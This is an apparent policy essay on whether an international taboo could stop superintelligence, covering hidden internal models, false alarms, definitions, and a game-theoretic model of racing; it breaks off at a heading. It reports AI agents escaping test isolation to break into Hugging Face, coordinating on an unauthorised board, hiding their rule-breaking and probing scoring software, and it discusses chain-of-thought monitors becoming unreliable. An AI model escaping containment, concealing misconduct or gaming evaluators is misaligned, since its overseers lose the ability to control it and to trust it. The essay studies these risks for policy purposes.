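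Traces in software sometimes reveal a product before it is announced. In the autumn of 2026, users found the names of three unannounced OpenAI and Anthropic models in a usage report, the code of a web page and a cloud provider's catalogue, according to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*. Outsiders can learn little about what a model can do from its name, and these names seem to have appeared only because the companies were preparing something for customers, which a government project would not have.

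Companies now regularly use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples. We know roughly how long outsiders waited for a few systems. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in 2023. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. The press reported rumours of it in November 2023 under the name Q*, but outsiders could not tell what it was.

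The delays known from 2026 are mostly shorter. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company published the model's test results six weeks later, on 7 April, in its *System Card* (2026). It judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected partners. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) revealed an unreleased research version of Claude by reporting a mathematical result.

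OpenAI also revealed an internal model through a mathematical result, announcing in about May 2026 that the model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The public learned of the model's bad behaviour only on 20 July, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). By then OpenAI had suspended its staff's access to the model and added safeguards, and it had restored limited access several weeks earlier. In one test the model had spent an hour finding a way round restrictions on its internet access, then posted its work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Other programmers saw the post and built on it, so the model itself had left a trace that outsiders could see.

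Employees can reveal what a company would rather announce later or not at all. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with an unreleased Claude model. On 15 November 2026 he asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it. Five days later he published it on his own website, writing "I just could not live if I waited even longer", as Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

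A larger leak followed within days. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing future ones to the public. Some of them want companies to stop training new models, so they may have had a reason to sound alarming. But neither company denied that the models exist in the replies Mills quotes.

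Greg Casar, who had sponsored the House bill to ban superintelligence, responded to the leak by demanding that the public hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Buck estimates that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate comes from a well-connected researcher who often talks to company staff, and he is not very sure of it. He expects outsiders to fall further behind if AI starts to speed up AI research greatly, because a company with a secure lead would be under less pressure to release its models. His sources might also stop gossiping.

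Some laws try to shorten the delay. California makes frontier developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every three months. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about the models. The state also has to rely largely on the companies' own account.

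All of these systems belong to American companies that compete for customers, investors and staff, and whose employees can talk to reporters. We also know the delays only for systems that eventually became public. A state project with security clearances and prison terms for leakers could stay secret for much longer. The difference in openness also favours Beijing, which can learn much more about American AI laboratories from the news than Washington can about Chinese ones.

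Governments can learn some of what is hidden from them by spying. An agent or an intercepted message could reveal the purpose of a training run, and anyone who can copy the weights can test the model. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files on its AI computing systems while he had secret ties to two Chinese companies. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may not be able to publish the evidence without exposing the spy. It can still threaten the violator privately, but other states have little reason to join in.

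### Missed programmes and false alarms

Outside observers can miss a real programme, as Western governments did with most of Biopreparat, or see one that isn't there. Those governments made both mistakes with Iraq. They badly underestimated its secret nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and that experience made them readier to assume later that it was hiding weapons programmes it no longer had.

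UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime foreign governments had to rely largely on satellites, defectors and records of purchases. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They cited a purchase of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had also described mobile germ weapons laboratories.

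The tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, and Curveball had invented his story. Analysts had also seen more trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites, but a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the apparent increase may have come from satellites photographing the sites more often. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

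Inspectors had done better. In the months before the invasion they found no stockpiles, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government didn't believe him. Many officials took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, because Iraq had cheated before and its leaders had been slow to cooperate.

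Evidence about AI would be similarly ambiguous. A large purchase of chips, a guarded data centre or an AI laboratory that stops publishing could all point to a secret project, but each also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Kiến Thức describes a small false alarm of this kind, in which somebody presented a file on Hugging Face as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos model. The file was a fake, and anyone could recreate its contents from the file names. Users could work that out because they had the file, but they could not have examined a closed building to disprove a rumour about it.

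False alarms would be common even if analysts were good at their work, because most large data centres do nothing forbidden. Suppose one of 100 sites hides a forbidden project, and analysts have a 90 per cent chance of flagging it and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other sites. They would probably catch the forbidden project, but they would also wrongly flag about five sites on average. Only about 15 per cent of flags would be correct.

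A false accusation weakens a taboo in two ways. If other governments punish a state even though it has held back, that state gains less from holding back. And if people believe a rival is already building superintelligence, building it seems less unthinkable, much as the KGB's briefings made it easier for Soviet scientists to accept work on germ weapons.

The accuser also loses credibility, which makes later violations harder to punish. In August 2013, after a real gas attack in Syria, the British Parliament voted against joining military strikes. Prime Minister David Cameron said during the debate that Iraq had poisoned the well of public opinion.

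If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, missing a project would be much worse than a false alarm, so governments would be tempted to act on weak evidence. The more often they did so, the less credible their accusations would become. Inspection gives an innocent state a way to clear itself, though accusers may ignore the result, as they did with Iraq. Without inspection, an innocent state can offer little more than the same denial a guilty state would give.

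### How long would outside observation work?

Outsiders can see some AI development. At present, a government could hardly build a data centre on the scale of New Carlisle without other governments noticing, and analysts can measure such sites fairly well. But outsiders often can't tell what a data centre is computing. A state that already has large commercial data centres could start a forbidden project in one of them without building anything new. Leaks and publicity have usually revealed American companies' capable models within weeks or months. There is no reason to expect the same of a secret government project, and even a delay of a few months might be too long.

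The physical traces will also become less useful if better methods reduce the hardware that a project needs. Satellites work best on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centres can fit inside existing buildings. A forbidden project that needed 1,000 megawatts today would need less than 100 in a little over three years if the requirement halved every year, or in about two years if it fell by two-thirds a year.

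These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how much hardware superintelligence would take. If the first superintelligence needed far more computing than any existing site has, satellites could remain useful for longer. A taboo might also slow the decline in hardware needs by discouraging research on more efficient methods. But if the decline continued, chip sales and satellite pictures would eventually reveal little about such projects, and governments would again have to rely on defectors for information.

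## Would anyone recognise the moment of violation?

When a state uses poison gas or explodes a nuclear weapon, other governments learn of it at about the same time, and each knows that the others know. This helps them respond together. A government that imposes sanctions alone loses trade and achieves little, so it wants to be confident that others will join in. After an unmistakable event, they can all start at the same time.

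There might never be a day when everyone can see that superintelligence has been built. Suppose ten governments have promised to punish anyone who builds it, and a company releases a slightly better AI system every two months. One government decides in March that the company has crossed the line, two more decide in July, and the rest are still waiting for a clearer case at the end of the year. All ten may be sincere, but the first government acts alone in March, and the company can point out that the other nine saw nothing wrong. Better outside observation would not solve this, because even governments with full access to the company's computers could disagree about whether its latest system was a superintelligence.

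### Several definitions and one model

The October 2025 statement is aimed at AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their draft treaty, "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but they want to stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research.

The American bill sets a lower bar, though its sponsors raised it between 3 and 23 September 2026. The test changed from matching people across "a broad range" of tasks to exceeding them "across most domains". The first summary by Sanders and Casar also covered AI that someone could easily modify to match people. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, leaves this out. In the Los Angeles Times, Associated Press journalists who received the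 bill before its release described the test as exceeding human cognitive ability, without mentioning domains. That may be shorthand, but a court would need to know whether a system that beats people at most things and fails badly at the rest is illegal.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test of these definitions. It is very good at programming and mathematics, but people still do better at some tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7 per cent in its standard set-up. OpenAI has not said how many operations Astra's training took. The figure is almost certainly above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, because Scher and colleagues put even gpt-oss-120B, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁴.

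| Rule | Does it cover Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | No | People still do better at some cognitive tasks |
| MIRI draft, definition | No | The same |
| MIRI draft, training limit | Almost certainly | Much smaller models already exceed 10²⁴ operations |
| US bill, summary of 3 September | Probably | Astra matches people at a broad range of tasks |
| US bill, press release of 23 September | Disputable | It depends on which domains count, and on whether the comparison is with average people or experts |

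Under the bill's earlier wording, Astra was probably a superintelligence. Within 20 days the sponsors had changed the wording, and whether the same model qualified became open to dispute. The bill's alternative test is whether an AI system could disempower humanity. That is closer to what people fear, but the only conclusive proof would be a system that did it. Without that proof, evaluators would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, and they would probably disagree.

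Courts often apply vague definitions, and an American judge could eventually settle what "most domains" means. States have no judge whose ruling they would all accept, so they would have to reach similar views on their own, quickly enough to act on them.

### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Whether AI progress looks gradual depends on the measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released several years of figures for perplexity, the measure the company relies on most. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training, so a lower value is better. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to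 the token that actually came next.

GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent. It would be hard to identify any point in that series as a violation.

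The models' abilities changed much more abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 started solving them one after another. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model would give the correct token a probability of about a half, but he doesn't know what they will be.

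Perplexity can also stay flat while models improve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2's large improvements came mostly from later rounds of training and from teaching models to reason step by step, which perplexity doesn't capture.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. Another model reached 30 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that used OpenAI's techniques for managing the information available to the model.

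This set off an argument about whether Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that is about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. Its president, Greg Brockman, said people could eventually see the model as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

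If governments had prohibited AGI, this might have been the moment of violation, and they would have argued about how to run the test. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publicise the higher score, but under a taboo it would have had reasons to publicise the lower one, and outsiders would have lost one of their clearest signs of progress.

The disagreement had not narrowed by November. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She was more worried about the people who control the technology.

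### Three candidates for a bright line

Governments could avoid some of these arguments by condemning something easier to recognise than superintelligence. A limit on training compute, the number of operations used in a training run, looks promising because it can be stated as a number, but an outsider who knows a data centre's capacity still can't tell how many operations went into one model.

The limit would also be a poor measure of danger. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, which is partly why Aguirre's cap is a thousand times the MIRI draft's. A fixed limit would also allow increasingly dangerous models as methods improved. A treaty with inspectors can work with an arbitrary number, but a taboo depends on people's sense that the act itself is wrong, and it is difficult to imagine them finding 10²⁴ operations wrong but 9 × 10²³ acceptable.

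A ban on AI that builds its successor without human involvement would be easier to explain. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that his bill targets this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Pachocki also thinks developers should "obviously avoid" a fully automated process with no human oversight. A norm benefits when some of the people best placed to break it already condemn the violation.

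But human involvement can shrink gradually. Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. A company could keep one employee to approve each step and claim that it had never violated the taboo. Outsiders could not tell from the building or its electricity bill whether that was true.

The danger might also come before full automation. Pachocki is most concerned about pretraining, the first phase of training. He thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, while people were still running the rest of the process. He doubts that research on controlling AI would keep up. A taboo on fully automated development would not forbid using AI to make these discoveries.

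OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would draw the line where developers can no longer monitor their systems well enough. Many models reason in words before they answer, and developers use software to check this reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. This monitoring works best if the developer never trains the model to make its reasoning look good, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide misconduct there.

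Pachocki had warned in September that the method was becoming less reliable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives his three reasons. Models' reasoning now mixes with messages that the company has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more thinking without putting it into words. Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

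In his November essay, Pachocki proposed that all developers stop at a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the software that reads chains of thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman adopted much of this plan eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI system they could not understand, even if it had exactly the goals its developers intended. Monitoring would be the main condition for passing the first limit, and later limits could rise as safety methods improve.

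This line matches the danger more closely than a compute limit does. A developer that can't tell what its system is doing will struggle to control it, even if the system took little computing to build. The line addresses the fear of losing control that motivates much of the campaign for a ban, but it would not stop a government from using a well-monitored system to dominate its rivals.

Outsiders, however, could not see a developer cross the perplexity milestone. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they use different data. His proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist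 Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes. Each developer would therefore judge whether its own monitoring was good enough, and would have a strong interest in deciding that it was.

OpenAI says that it paused training in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and it wants every leading developer to make the same commitment. Even if they all did, each could still claim that its own system was under control.

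A limit on data centres would be much easier to monitor. Sanders wants a national moratorium on building them, and satellites could reveal a breach. But such a limit would also forbid new data centres for ordinary cloud computing, and it would miss a forbidden project at an existing site. In general, limits that are easier for outsiders to monitor seem to correspond less closely to the danger.

Employees are better placed than foreign governments to recognise a violation. An engineer knows whether the company can still follow a model's reasoning, and whether people still make the important decisions in its research. A taboo on building AI that nobody can monitor could therefore work through employees, even if foreign governments could never check for themselves whether a company had crossed the line. But it would depend on the conscience of a few hundred people and on how safe it was for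 them to speak up.

### Could an accident supply the moment?

Accidents might give governments a moment they all recognise, which development does not provide. The best example so far began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Over three days, agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from the internet broke into Hugging Face.

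Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI told the public later that month, and afterwards acknowledged that the agents had reached four other publicly available services, as MeriTalk reports.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a fuller account on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents acknowledged to one another they were breaking their instructions, and tried to hide it. Axios describes them as looking for answers to their assignment, but METR thought they were mainly trying to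 learn how the test's scoring software worked.

By then Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test.

These incidents quickly changed what politicians were willing to propose. Sanders' office gave them as the reason for the bill that he and Casar announced on 3 September. That month, ten House members from both parties also urged House leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But OpenAI released Astra, a more powerful model, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and could still present it as an achievement less than two months after the break-in.

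The break-in had a victim, a date and a known culprit, which most AI development lacks. But people could reasonably draw different conclusions from it. An engineer might want safer tests, a chief executive might want slower progress, and Sanders wanted a ban. OpenAI had broken no rule against building such agents, so much of the criticism was about how it had contained them. If governments had already agreed on a limit, the same accident might have proved that OpenAI had exceeded it.

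Accidents also reveal only some kinds of project. OpenAI's agents became visible because they attacked somebody outside the company, and only OpenAI's own investigation connected them to the attack. If agents escaped from a secret state programme, the state could stay silent or blame criminals. A better-controlled programme might have no accidents, however close it came to superintelligence.

### A violation without a second chance

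Even an obvious violation strengthens a taboo only if people can still react to it. The gas attacks of the First World War, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Syrian gas attack of 2013 helped build or renew taboos because most of the world survived them and could say they must not happen again.

Scher and colleagues think a first superintelligence might not leave that opportunity. In their view, humanity could probably survive most AI catastrophes, including large cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but not a system that could permanently take power away from people. They expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. If they are right, a taboo against superintelligence would have to work the first time, which no earlier taboo had to do.

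The argument depends on how likely the first superintelligence is to escape control. Suppose, for illustration, that each superintelligence had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The world would probably survive the first violation and could punish it. But the chance of surviving seven violations would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so the taboo would need to recover quickly.

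A violation that ended well might also weaken the taboo. Gas attacks leave burned and choking victims, but a state that built a superintelligence and kept it under control might announce new medicines. Other governments would find it hard to condemn that state while asking for the medicines, and some would conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

Campaigners can reply that lesser violations would come first. OpenAI's agents were nowhere near superintelligence, yet they escaped, cooperated and hid what they were doing. Everyone survived, and the incidents were reported. Governments could also set the limit well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, for example, aim to stop development before AI can automate AI research. The first state to break such a rule would probably not end the world, so others could punish it and reaffirm the rule, as they have done with poison gas.

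This is a good answer as long as failures stay visible as systems improve. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising tests. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would give fewer warnings, even though it might be more dangerous. Developers will also fix the failures that embarrass them. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without making the agents more trustworthy, and the public would then have heard much less about them.

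Governments also need time to act on a warning. Sanders and Casar announced their bill less than eight weeks after the break-in began, which is fast for a legislature. But the bill was still in committee at the start of December, and Pachocki estimates that the burst of discoveries he worries about could begin the following year.

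## Can a taboo hold against the promise of decisive advantage?

A government might still decide to break a taboo even if it could recognise a violation at once. Armies could manage without gas, as could the United States without germ weapons under Nixon. Sceptics of a taboo think superintelligence is different, because the first state to build it might be able to dominate all the others. A government that held back would be relying on its rivals' self-restraint to keep its independence, and the shame of breaking a taboo looks small compared with that risk. The winner might even escape the shame, since nobody would be in a position to punish it.

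This objection assumes that superintelligence would bring dominance and that its builder could control it. Both are open to doubt, but a government may act on them even if they are wrong.

### Where the claim comes from

The usual form of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological and general lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this definition and traces how the idea reached American policy. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan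 Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

The most discussed strategy paper on the subject is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power.

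Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how this might happen in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the strategy paper. A state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent new weapons, such as better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. The speed of development would matter more than any single weapon, because rivals would still be working out how to counter one weapon when the state developed the next.

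The argument has to account for nuclear weapons, since a state that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) addresses this problem. Nuclear deterrence works if each side's weapons can survive a first strike, because the attacker then faces near-certain retaliation. A state that could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons first, or destroy most of them and shoot down the rest, would not have to fear retaliation.

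### Would the first builder really dominate?

Being first to build advanced AI may not give a state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but gain little over a rival at level 29. The leader would therefore need a long lead, which rivals can shorten by training their own models to imitate the leader's products or by stealing the leader's weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on the five-level security scale the paper cites, where level five means a developer can withstand attacks by the best-resourced states.

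Military power also takes time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. A superintelligence might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to mass-produce the drone, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

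Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that rivals that fell behind in AI could probably still protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. They also note that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote in 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a six-month gap could matter much more in an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research by themselves. If AI compressed ten years of research into one, a rival six months behind would be five years behind at the old pace. Whether this would happen depends partly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which nobody knows yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a very fast recursion would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage.

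AI can already be a powerful weapon. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is right, a state that had such a model before its rivals could harm them badly. But the model alone would not enable it to disarm them, occupy them or stop them from building a similar model a few months later.

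Some recent work treats the question as open. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, tries to distinguish early leads in AGI that would bring lasting economic dominance from those that would bring only temporary gains. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on a policy exercise, participants' beliefs about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered policies that might have helped American AI development but made a crisis with China more dangerous.

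This result is a problem for a taboo because a government may break it without being convinced that superintelligence would bring dominance. It may be enough that the government thinks there is a one-in-five chance of dominance and that its rival thinks so too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage as a driver of a dangerous race. It recommends making the United States better able to withstand a rival's advanced AI, so that it would have less reason to fear coming second.

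### Can a state use what nobody can control?

Campaigners' main reply is that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon because its builder could not control it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that developing "a technology that no one can control" is in no state's interest. He contrasts this with a nuclear weapon, which can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. Miotti similarly writes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building such a technology. Max Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race", as do Yudkowsky and Soares in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website.

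If governments accepted this reply, they would need far less of a taboo, because self-interest would deter them from building, just as it deters them from poisoning their own water supply. A state could decide not to build without knowing what its rivals were doing, although it would still want to stop them from building.

But governments may not accept it. They would have to believe that their own engineers are so unlikely to keep control of the AI that the attempt isn't worth the risk. A similar risk did not stop the Soviet germ weapons programme. Lord Hunt, a former British minister who supports a moratorium, concedes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage. He hopes that the danger of losing control of their own military systems will outweigh that incentive.

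Even these campaigners want enforcement as well as a taboo. Miotti calls for a "trust but verify" agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares think some governments might fail to understand the danger.

Other critics reject the idea that AI would escape control. A reply to Miotti's essay, also published in Persuasion, calls it preposterous to expect machines to develop their own goals and exterminate humanity. The reply also argues that intelligence is too varied to measure on one scale, and that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely because nearly all processes eventually reach a limit. On this view, AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to develop vaccines, and a ban could deprive people of that protection.

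Parts of this reply are weak. It says users can now inspect a chatbot's deliberations by clicking its "thinking" indicator, but, as Pachocki warned, such written reasoning is becoming less reliable. An AI system can also do serious harm without wanting to exterminate anyone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. And the limit to self-improvement, if there is one, could be far above human ability.

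Anyone who rejects the danger because they expect AI to stop improving soon should also doubt that racing would bring a decisive advantage, since the leader would have trouble staying far ahead of everyone else if progress stopped. The people with the strongest motive to build are those who expect AI to become enormously powerful and also expect to control it.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how these beliefs interact. A state is deciding whether to build superintelligence, and it builds if

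(1 − *q*)*A* − *qL* − *T* > −*r*[(1 − *q*)*R* + *qL*]

The left side is the state's expected value from building. The chance of losing control is *q*. If the state keeps control, it gains *A*, and if it loses control, it suffers *L*, as does everyone else. *T* is the state's loss from breaking the taboo, including sanctions and damage to its reputation. The right side is the state's expected value from holding back. Its rival then builds with probability *r*, and the state loses *R* if the rival keeps control or *L* if it doesn't. The model assumes that building first stops the rival from building.

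Suppose that *A* and *R* are both 100, *L* is 1,000 and *T* is 10. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 15 per cent and the chance that the rival builds is 50 per cent.

- If the state builds, it can expect 85 − 150 − 10 = −75.
- If it holds back, it can expect −0.5 × (85 + 150) = −117.5.

So the state builds. It would prefer that neither side built, an outcome worth 0 to both, but it expects waiting to be even worse than building. Its rival, reasoning the same way, also builds if it can.

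Building pays only when *q* is below a certain threshold. The threshold changes with the other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Building pays if the chance of losing control is below |
|---|---|
| The rival will not build (*r* = 0) | 8% |
| The rival has a 10% chance of building (*r* = 0.1) | 10% |
| The rival has a 50% chance of building (*r* = 0.5) | 22% |
| *r* = 0.5, without a taboo (*T* = 0) | 23% |
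| The rival has a 90% chance of building (*r* = 0.9) | 62% |
| *r* = 0.5, but losing control is ten times worse (*L* = 10,000) | 3% |
| *r* = 0.5, but success brings only a modest advantage (*A* = *R* = 20) | 4% |

In this example, the taboo's direct penalty hardly matters. Removing it raises the threshold only from 22 to 23 per cent, while raising the rival's chance of building from 10 to 50 per cent more than doubles the threshold. A state that is nearly certain its rival will build may build too, even if it thinks disaster is more likely than not.

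A taboo could still make a difference by changing what governments expect their rivals to do. Suppose that *q* is 10 per cent. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of building, the penalty for breaking the taboo would have to be at least 85, almost the whole value of success, to deter the state. If the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of building, a penalty of 9 is enough. A taboo that convinced each side that the other would hold back would therefore not need a large penalty, but without inspection, both sides would be hard to convince.

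The taboo also matters more when there is less to gain from breaking it. With the modest advantage in the last row, removing the taboo would raise the threshold from about 4 to about 6 per cent. A taboo would therefore restrain governments more easily if campaigners could persuade them that superintelligence won't bring dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Each country then does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because dominance is doubtful. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But it still does worse if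 it holds back while its rival races, so these payoffs support restraint only if each country is confident that the other will hold back. They respond that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal speed or at a faster, riskier one. If being first is worth more than the perceived extra risk, both are likely to speed up. If the perceived risk outweighs the benefit of being first, they may still speed up, but an agreement not to becomes more stable. The model assumes that one country will develop AGI, so it can't show whether a taboo could stop both.

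### What the model leaves out

In the worked example, *T* is a fixed penalty, but without inspection the expected penalty depends on the chance of discovery. A penalty of 50 with a one-in-five chance of discovery has the same expected value as a certain penalty of 10.

Building first may not stop the rival either. If the rival builds a superintelligence anyway, the first state's risk of disaster adds to the rival's instead of replacing it. Building would then look considerably worse than it does in the table.

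The chances also depend on what the state does. A rival that notices the state's project is more likely to start its own, and both may become more careless as they hurry, which raises *q*. Each government may also believe its own engineers are more careful than the other side's. It would then see its own project as fairly safe and its rival's as a danger to everyone, and feel justified in building first.

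The model also leaves out war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. A state that learned of a rival's project could attack it instead of copying it, and the fear of such an attack might deter the rival or lead it to hide the project. The model omits the commercial gains from AI as well, which could make building it attractive even to a government that doesn't expect dominance.

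More fundamentally, the model assumes that officials do the calculation. If building superintelligence became as unthinkable as acquiring nuclear weapons did in Sweden and Switzerland, officials wouldn't add up *T* at all, and the example would greatly underestimate the taboo. But governments that talk about winning an AI race are already doing the calculation, so for now the model is probably closer to how they think.

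### Threatening sabotage instead of inspecting

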